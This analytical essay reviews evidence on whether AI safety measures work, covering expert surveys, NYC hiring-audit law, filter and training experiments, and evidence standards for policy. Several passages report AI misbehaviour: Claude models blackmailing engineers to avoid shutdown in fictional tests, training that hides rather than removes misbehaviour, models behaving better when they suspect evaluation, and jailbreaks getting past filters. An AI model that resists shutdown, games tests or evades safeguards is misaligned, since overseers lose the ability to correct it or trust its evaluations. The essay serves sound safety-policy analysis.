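Even rough figures would help officials who have to act before the evidence is clear. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw criticised the world's risk management frameworks, though not the report itself, for "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". A separate UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned in July 2026 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

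Cautious wording can also hide how worried an expert is. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published in September 2026, Bengio, who chairs the report, said that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". Readers might not expect this from the report's table, published seven months earlier, which rates five of the 17 safeguards "effective" or better.

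The defence is convincing for real-world harm, where data are scarce, but less so for laboratory results, which exist for several of the safeguards. The interim report argued that estimates too uncertain to rely on can still inform decisions and make people's assumptions clear. The finding that attackers succeed about half the time when given ten tries is a good model because it gives a number, the test conditions and the data source. Bengio and colleagues could have added the same details to each verdict in the table. Many entries would have been blank, but regulators would know which safeguards still need testing.

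## Asking experts which measures work

When nobody has tested a measure, a regulator can still ask specialists whether they expect it to work. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an early survey of specialists, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran in April and May 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers sent 92 experts 50 statements, each naming something that companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 51 experts who replied, about half worked for such companies.

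A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The exception was the statement that a company should notify other developers before releasing a powerful model. For seven practices, including third-party audits, red teaming and assessing a model's risks before release, 98% of respondents agreed. The average agreement across all statements was 85%.

With approval this high, the results hardly help a regulator who can enforce only five of the practices. The statements are worded abstractly. The one about audits, for instance, doesn't specify who pays the auditor or what happens when a model fails. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this wording raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support gives standards writers something to build on. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement, so they didn't spend long on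 such details.

The survey was also about what companies should do, rather than what works. A respondent might favour audits because they are cheap, or because the public has a right to know what is in a model, without expecting them to prevent much harm. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so they can't tell these motives apart.

Company employees supported the practices more strongly overall, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for people from civil society. But they were less supportive of some of the practices that would constrain their employers most. On pausing development when a model shows dangerous abilities, they averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9. On notifying the government before a release, they averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. Neither gap was statistically significant, since the survey had only 25 company employees and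 13 academics, but both are in the direction one would expect from self-interest.

### The 2024 survey

Uuk and colleagues thought the earlier survey was too general, because it dealt with AGI as a whole and not with particular risks. They chose four risks that the AI Act's recitals mention:

- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattacks;
- damage to democratic processes;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
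- harmful bias and discrimination.

They then looked for measures in academic papers, company policies and government documents, using their own judgement about which to include. Their criteria included whether experts had recommended a measure for similar risks and whether it had worked in related fields. In June 2024, 15 people at a conference in California rated 37 candidates, and Uuk and colleagues used the results to draw up a final list of 27. Even the measures that later ranked lowest had therefore already passed an earlier selection.

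Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk if the makers of the largest models adopted it. That came to 108 ratings each, which may help explain why another 29 people started the survey but did not finish. Respondents could also answer "I don't know", or "not feasible" if they thought the science was too immature. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and many explained their choices. The written answers filled about 120 pages.

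The table gives the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would reduce each risk. The last column gives the share who put the measure among their ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | Chemical to nuclear | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
| Risk assessment before release | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
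| Third-party audit before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 75% | 66% | 82% | 80% | 39% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Restrictions on a model's capabilities | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Advanced information security | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% | 41% |
| Careful selection of training data | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% | 33% |
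| Registering large training runs in advance | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% | 18% |
| Training a model to be harmless | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Unlearning | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Picking ten of the 27 measures at random would select each one 37% of the time. Compared with that rate, third-party audits were very popular and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, was very unpopular.

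### Why the experts chose as they did

Many respondents compared incident reporting to the practice in aviation, where airlines and pilots report accidents and near-misses so that others can avoid them. Several wanted AI companies to report near-misses too. One warned that recipients could get more information than they could handle.

Supporters of audits thought outsiders would be less biased than a company's own staff. But they pointed out that auditors have no standard methods and may not be independent or competent enough. Respondents also worried about bias in risk assessments, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe. Some doubted that anyone could foresee all the risks of a new model.

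Respondents had more technical objections to unlearning. They thought the methods were too new, that users might recover the removed knowledge, and that something as diffuse as a bias is hard to remove because so much else in the model is connected to it. They thought safety drills, in which staff rehearse an emergency, were useful for sudden disasters but much less so for slow ones. The ratings fit this view, as 63% thought drills would reduce risks ranging from chemical to nuclear, but only 34% thought they would reduce bias.

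Respondents added their own suggestions, such as fines, liability for damage and a safety research organisation funded by the companies and run by the government. Several proposed A/B tests of models already in use, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. These tests would measure effects directly, but Uuk and colleagues mention them only in passing.

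### The ranking depends on the risk and the way of counting

The experts had less confidence in almost every measure for risks to democracy than for other risks. Median agreement across the 27 measures was 70% for chemical to nuclear risks, 67% for critical sectors, 58% for bias and 51% for democracy. A country mainly worried about its elections therefore has less reason to rely on this list than one mainly worried about chemical weapons.

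Some measures also ranked very differently depending on the risk. Restricting what a model can do came seventh for critical sectors and second from last for bias, which makes sense, because a model with fewer abilities can still treat people unfairly. Data selection was near the bottom for critical sectors but in the top ten for bias. But Uuk and colleagues' three strongest measures stayed above 60% for every risk.

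The ranking changes again if only strong agreement counts. Uuk and colleagues combined "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", which put third-party audits second for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If they had counted only "strongly agree", audits would have tied for eighth, behind measures such as whistleblower protection and risk thresholds.

Agreement that a measure would work was sometimes low partly because many respondents answered "I don't know". Between 25% and 30% did so about unlearning, depending on the risk, and between 21% and 25% did so about advanced information security. For critical sectors, 48 of the 76 respondents thought better security would work and 16 didn't know. Leaving out those 16 raises agreement from 63% to 80%, so the lower figure is a poor reason to neglect security.

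Uuk and colleagues combined the ratings and the top-ten choices into a list of eight priority measures: third-party audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, risk assessment before release, risk-focused governance (such as a board risk committee), thresholds for intolerable risk, filters, and outside assessment of a company's testing procedures. They note that more than 40% of respondents put each of these in their top ten, and that more than half agreed it would work for every risk. Staged release and investment in safety relative to capabilities were left off the list, although both also meet these conditions and each received one fewer top-ten vote than filters.

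### What the ratings can support

The survey measured how many experts expected a measure to work, which is different from how well they expected it to work. Imagine that 90% of experts believe measure A would reduce a risk by 5%, while 60% believe measure B would cut it in half. Everyone else expects no effect. A wins the survey by 90% to 60%. But the average expected reduction is 4.5% for A and 30% for B, so a regulator who could afford only one should choose B. (Some respondents might not consider a 5% reduction effective, but Uuk and colleagues did not set a minimum.)

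The results were more favourable still because respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This was meant to separate a measure's value from problems of enforcement, which is reasonable if the results are going to lawmakers, who can change the law. But some measures depend more on good execution than others. Suppose that a well-run audit removes 40% of a risk and a well-built filter removes 30%, while bad ones do nothing. If half the audits and 90% of the filters are good, audits remove 20% of the risk and filters 27%, but the survey would still favour audits.

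Audits seem to be this kind of measure, since respondents complained that auditors lack standard methods and independence. The same instruction may explain part of the enthusiasm for incident reporting, because reports help only if somebody acts on them.

The question about feasibility was also narrow: it covered scientific and technical maturity, not cost or politics. At least 91% of respondents considered each measure feasible. Checking customers' identities was the measure most often called infeasible, by 9% of respondents. OpenAI already listed this among its safety best practices in 2023, according to Schuett and colleagues, so some respondents may have been thinking of practical obstacles anyway.

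Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. About 52 of the experts approached worked in industry, and roughly 12% of them completed the survey, compared with 28% of the other experts. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical knowledge about how to carry out the measures, and that academics and non-profit staff may worry more about AI than people in companies do. The 2023 survey had the opposite imbalance. Third-party audits and risk assessments did well in both surveys, which is some evidence that their popularity doesn't depend on where respondents work.

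The panels were not entirely independent of the documents they were judging. Uuk and colleagues criticised six frameworks, and their respondents included contributors to two of them. Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman, who worked on the Berkeley profile, answered the 2023 survey. People who have recommended a measure in print are likely to rate it well, but excluding them would remove the people who have thought about it most.

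All 76 respondents rated all four risks, although only 12 specialised in chemical to nuclear risks and eight in critical infrastructure. Most of the ratings for biological weapons therefore came from people who work on something else. Small gaps in the ranking also mean little. A result of 80% from a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. For chemical to nuclear risks, the gap between audits and outside assessment of testing procedures was three people.

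Uuk and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including response bias, the shortage of people from industry and the assumption that measures would be carried out well. They call for larger samples and empirical evidence that the measures work. They defend their approach by citing the respondents' qualifications, range of fields and written reasons. The panel was well qualified, and 92% had relevant publications, but it was less senior than Uuk and colleagues suggest. They say most respondents held senior positions, yet classify 25% as senior and 57% as mid-level.

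A better defence of the survey is that some of the respondents' judgements have held up. They doubted unlearning partly because users might recover the removed knowledge, and later research has shown that users can. They preferred selecting the training data, and the effects of that do seem to last longer. They also favoured filters against biological and similar risks, and the second edition of the International AI Safety Report rates filters highly. But the report also rates training on human ratings as effective, whereas respondents ranked training for harmlessness close to the bottom.

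This comparison is only possible for technical measures, because laboratories have tested those. Seven of the eight priority measures are about organisation, disclosure or outside scrutiny, so there is little to compare the experts' opinions with. Experts can also be slow to notice a problem. In 2023, they scored containing dangerous models, for example by cutting them off from outside networks, slightly below average among the 50 practices, three years before the containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

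### An inventory of 831 measures

A researcher could also look for agreement among frameworks' recommendations instead of surveying individuals. The inventory by Saeri and colleagues makes this possible, although they compiled it to give people a common vocabulary. They sorted 815 of their 831 measures into four categories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
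| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Disclosing risks (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Engineering models for safety (38) |

All 13 documents include risk management, and 12 include testing and auditing. The inventory has only nine measures for aligning models with human values and eight for releasing them in stages. Three documents recommend protections against conflicts of interest, such as limits on how much of a company one investor can own.

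These counts are a poor guide to importance, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Whistleblower protection accounts for ten of the 831 measures, yet 54% of the experts in the 2024 survey put it in their top ten. The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Testing would look less popular if the UK government's list had recommended it once instead of describing a dozen kinds of test. That list supplies 170 entries, NIST 203 and the Berkeley profile 80, which together make up more than half of the total. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report supplies 26.

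The 13 documents are also not independent. They include both expert surveys, and Uuk and colleagues took some of their measures from the 2023 survey, the UK list and the Berkeley profile. A measure can therefore appear in a list, in a survey based on that list, and in an inventory that counts both, even if all three mentions come from one person's idea.

Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate whether the measures work, but they recommend connecting each one to the risks it should reduce. According to the project's website, they also plan a systematic review of frameworks, because they chose the first 13 documents without a full search. That review would find more measures, but finding out whether they work would require a review of experiments.

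The technical category is the smallest of the four and the easiest to study in a laboratory. A team can switch a filter on and off in an afternoon, but testing a board committee would mean comparing whole companies over several years.

### An estimate for all measures together

Some later surveys have asked for more exact opinions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about risk thresholds. It is far more detailed than the 2024 survey, which had a single item on thresholds, but it still measures only experts' agreement.

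Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who also produced the inventory, came closer to estimating an effect in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 with the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm from 24 risks between late 2025 and late 2030. The levels included catastrophe, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

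They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The difference between the two is the experts' estimate of what such efforts would achieve, which is closer to the definition of effectiveness than anything in the 2024 survey.

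Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

The fall from 18 to five could reflect only small changes in probability. The count would fall by as much if 13 risks each went from 11% to 9%, a relative drop of less than a fifth. Saeri and colleagues warn that 10% is only a reference point and that slightly different definitions of harm could move a risk across it. The estimated effect is larger for at least one risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6% under business as usual and no more than 10% with mitigations, a relative reduction of about 40% or more.

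We can't tell from this which measures account for the difference between the scenarios. "Pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" could mean audits to one expert and export controls to another. The experts also knew which scenario was meant to be safer, and few people would predict that sensible precautions have no effect. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

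Some of the experts' comments explain why they expected certain risks to persist. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one participant who called the centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Safeguards on a model would do little about that. The initiative suggests competition policy and labour protection for such problems, but neither is among the 27 measures in the 2024 survey.

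Large companies don't seem to share the experts' priorities. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the Delphi ratings with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge, and reports no sign that companies more often acknowledge the risks experts rated most severe. In the scenario with mitigations, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.26 (confidence interval −0.65 to 0.20), so a weak relationship in either direction is possible.

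A more useful survey would combine the strengths of these studies by naming one measure, describing how well companies are likely to carry it out, and asking experts by what percentage it would reduce a specified harm. If the harm were measurable in a trial, such as the number of successful jailbreaks in a month, researchers could later check the answers and learn whose judgement to trust on questions no trial can settle.

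### The eight priority measures and the EU Code

Uuk and colleagues wrote for the people drafting the EU's Code of Practice, so the final Code is a natural place to look for their eight measures. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the survey, was also involved in the Code, though according to the paper the survey began before that work and is unrelated to it. Any overlap is therefore weak evidence that two groups reached the same conclusion independently.

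| Priority measure | Agreement across the four risks | What the Code asks of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% | Outside testing of the model, with exceptions |
| Incident reporting and information sharing | 70–91% | Reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | No commitment of its own |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required, with a report to the AI Office |
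| Risk-focused governance | 59–79% | People and resources to oversee, manage and check risks |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 51–78% | Risk tiers that the company sets itself |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One of several suggested safeguards |
| Outside assessment of testing procedures | 63–83% | Reports to the AI Office; outsiders mainly test the model |

The closest match is risk assessment before release, which several of the Code's ten commitments cover. Incident reporting is also close, although the experts rated a broader measure that included near-misses and security threats. Several experts especially valued near-misses because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

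The Code is weaker on audits, because it has two exceptions to the duty to use outside testers. One is for companies that can't find anybody qualified, a real shortage that the experts also mentioned. But this exception could remove the measure most respondents put in their top ten when a kind of risk is too new for qualified testers to be available.

The survey's measures differ most from the Code's on thresholds. The experts rated red lines that a third party would set and that would immediately halt development or release, while the Code lets companies set their own tiers. The 51–78% agreement therefore can't count as support for the Code's version, which the experts didn't rate. Respondents who favoured thresholds because they distrust companies' judgement might have rated that version much lower.

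The survey's assumptions also don't fully match the Code, since signing is voluntary and the EU unit that evaluates models is small. If respondents had rated the eight measures in the form the Code provides, the percentages would probably have been lower, and support for audits might have fallen more than support for filters.

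## Studies that measured effects, and how much evidence to require

The experts in the 2024 survey rated third-party audits assuming that the law required them, companies carried them out well and a competent regulator oversaw them. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, so we can see what happens when only some of these conditions are met.

### Hiring audits in New York

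Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to select applicants or decide on promotions. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7.

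Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The idea was that job seekers would avoid such employers, who would then have a reason to buy fairer software.

This can only work if job seekers find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

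That may not be mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether this describes them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may give its recruiters' views slightly more weight than its software. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

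The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of the auditors' clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. A low ratio could help somebody sue the employer, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day per violation.

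Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one low ratio among many is enough to put an audit in this group. The bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

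*s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50% of the men, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8. But if all 50 were women, the tool selected between 27% and 60% of women, depending on how many of the 50 it selected, and the ratio is between 0.53 and 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants are instead split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% might be below 0.8.

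Some auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when there are too few real records. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores can't show how the software treats anyone. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

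The city did not catch many of these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of them never reached the department.

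According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from work by the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union researchers, so the department was not finding employers that the researchers had missed. The department has since promised to improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff, and is paying more attention to decisions made by algorithms.

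Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. However, some auditors had reused old data, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool itself had changed. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. That change helps applicants only if the employer's recruiters are fairer than its software, and the law doesn't require anybody to audit recruiters.

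Researchers could get a better answer by sending out fictitious applications in New York and in a city without such a law. Suppose that before the law, employers in both New York and Chicago invited white applicants to interviews 10 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black applicants. If the gap later fell to 6 points in New York and 9 in Chicago, the law would have narrowed it by about 3 points, assuming nothing else had affected the gap in just one of the cities. A researcher starting now would have to take the pre-law figures from older experiments.

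In the 2024 survey, 79% of the experts agreed that third-party audits would reduce bias. They were rating audits of general-purpose models before release, which would cover much more than the selection rates audited in New York. The city also met only the first of the survey's three conditions. New York's results therefore don't disprove the experts' opinion, which was about audits the city has not had.

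### Two ways to train a model

Training methods are much easier to test than audit laws, because a researcher can give copies of the same model different training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind at Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and ran three "honeypot" tests, in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as sabotaging research. The amounts of material are in tokens (words or parts of words).

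| Extra training material | Amount | Misbehaviour in the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More material of this improved kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

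On these tests alone, the last two methods would have looked equally good, apart from the cost. But the researchers also ran a broader automated assessment of behaviour in other situations. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on honeypot-like scenarios risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

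The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released to the public. Anthropic had trained it on honeypot scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Details that a framework would never mention also made a large difference. Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. In a related study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical final training but adopted different values because they had earlier trained on different documents. How well "train the model to be harmless" works therefore depends on how it is done. Respondents to the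 2024 survey, who rated it poorly, had to give one rating to methods that may work very well or hardly at all.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, mostly on models smaller than its largest. Kutasov and colleagues write that even a score of 0% is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". The scenarios are also fictional, so the experiments can't show how much real harm the training prevents.

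### A filter with and without attackers who adapt

Filters are just as easy to switch on and off. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks to the same model with and without filters on its inputs and outputs. The filters reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%.

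This is close to what a regulator needs, since it gives the benefit, the inconvenience to honest users and the price. But the test used machine-written jailbreaks, which don't adapt when they fail. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. Neither test measured how many blocked users would have found the same help elsewhere.

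### Incident reporting in hospitals

Many of the surveyed experts had aviation's incident reporting in mind as a model for AI. Hospitals borrowed the same model, and in 2015 Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting systems. They found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after reports, but little evidence that patients came to less harm.

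One reason may be that staff don't report most of the harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospital staff had reported a set of harmful events that doctors had found in patients' medical records. Staff had reported 14% of the events. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Staff did not think of the remaining 61% as something to report.

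A regulator who only counts reports can therefore be badly misled. Suppose a hospital has 100 harmful events a year and its staff report 14 of them. After a campaign to increase reporting, the hospital learns enough to prevent 20 events a year, and staff report 40 of the remaining 80. Harmful events have fallen by 20%, but reports have almost tripled. The inspector general could find unreported events because the medical records were a separate source. For AI, outsiders could check a random sample of a company's logs for unreported incidents.

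Reporting may work despite the lack of evidence, because hospitals often introduced it together with other safety programmes, which makes its own effect hard to isolate. It might also help more in AI than in hospitals. A developer that finds a flaw in a model can sometimes correct it for every user at once, while a hospital that learns from a mistake on one ward still has to change the habits of hundreds of people.

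### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Randomised trials are possible in this field even when the subject is dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

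Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of those without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to exclude a large effect in either direction. People with language models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

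The trial measured a risk rather than a mitigation, because the models' safety filters were off. Adding a third group with the filters on would be simple, but it would not have shown much in 2025, since even a perfect filter could prevent very little if unfiltered models barely help.

Suppose that a later model raises the success rate to 20%, while people with only the internet stay at 7%. A perfect filter would bring the rate back to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 105 people with the filter and 105 without it, which is not many more than Hong and colleagues had.

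The trial also provides a rare test of expert predictions. In a companion study, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group would succeed. Both figures were much too high, but the trial was too small to rule out the prediction that the models would roughly double the success rate.

Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A developer could install a filter that removes this whole advantage and report a large reduction in risk, even if the filter had little effect on what a beginner can do in a laboratory. The experiment with the ACM's code of ethics had a similar weakness, because participants only said what they would do.

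### Rare disasters, new models and suspicious models

A trial like this works because people succeed or fail often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare to study this way. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a measure halved that chance, a trial would need about 4,700 company-years with the measure and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten companies in each group, the trial would take about 470 years.

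A good record can also be misleading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a chance of failure as high as 28% per flight.

Researchers can count more frequent events instead, such as near-misses or successful jailbreaks. But a measure that prevents many small incidents doesn't necessarily prevent large ones. If a filter stopped thousands of curious amateurs but none of the few skilled people who could cause a catastrophe, incidents would fall sharply while the chance of a catastrophe would hardly change.

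Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Two new models came out during the novice trial, one four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues published their results six months later, and developers have since replaced the tested models with much stronger ones.

One solution is to keep a trial running and change what it tests. In the RECOVERY trial, British doctors added and dropped COVID-19 treatments without starting a new trial each time. An AI trial could keep the same laboratory and tasks and recruit new people for each generation of models. The problem is smaller for organisational measures, because a finding about how auditors behave when their clients pay them will probably still hold when the next model comes out.

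Finally, a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it suspects 95% of them after more training, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer could report that the training had cut misbehaviour almost in half, although the model would behave the same as before in real use.

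To guard against this, Kutasov and colleagues mainly used models whose original training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the training data couldn't have included it. The models might still have detected that the story was contrived. A developer could avoid the problem with A/B tests on real users, as some experts in the 2024 survey suggested. Such tests would be reasonable for a small change to a filter, but not for a safeguard against mass casualties.

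### Should regulators wait?

Casper and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for strong evidence, because waiting makes it harder to get. Companies have much of the evidence and publish what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. It is also easier to check whether a model insults a minority than to detect a slight tendency to describe its members less favourably. A government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect whatever is hard to study or has never happened.

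They add that industries have demanded more proof to delay regulation, and they quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay. But it doesn't show that every demand for evidence is a delaying tactic, and some rules are useless.

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made the strongest short case for the other side in September 2024, when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Newsom warned that it could hold back useful innovation and give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. An ineffective rule can make people less careful as well as costing money.

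New York's audit law supports his argument, because an applicant who believed some of the claims made about these audits would be worse off than one who had never heard of the law. Gerchick and colleagues found a software vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when the race or sex of most applicants was missing.

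Others want the standard of proof to depend on the policy. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, and 16 co-authors argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that a "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risk. Casper and colleagues call the paper's plan for reaching that standard too vague, and complain that five of its 17 authors did not disclose their ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't refute it.

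Casper and colleagues accept something similar. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In their view, knowing too little can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce duties such as registering models, letting outsiders assess them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents, because these produce knowledge. They list 15 such policies and count that, as of February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the UK had only one, its AI institute.

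The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani and others argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025) that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The same year, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the law on company safety frameworks, which also requires developers to report serious incidents.

This middle position is the most convincing, but it has a weakness, as New York's Local Law 144 shows. The law is process regulation, and it has produced documents but little evidence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive of audits, a ban on overwriting old ones, and version numbers for tools. Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them should also have to say so, because otherwise nobody can work out how many comply.

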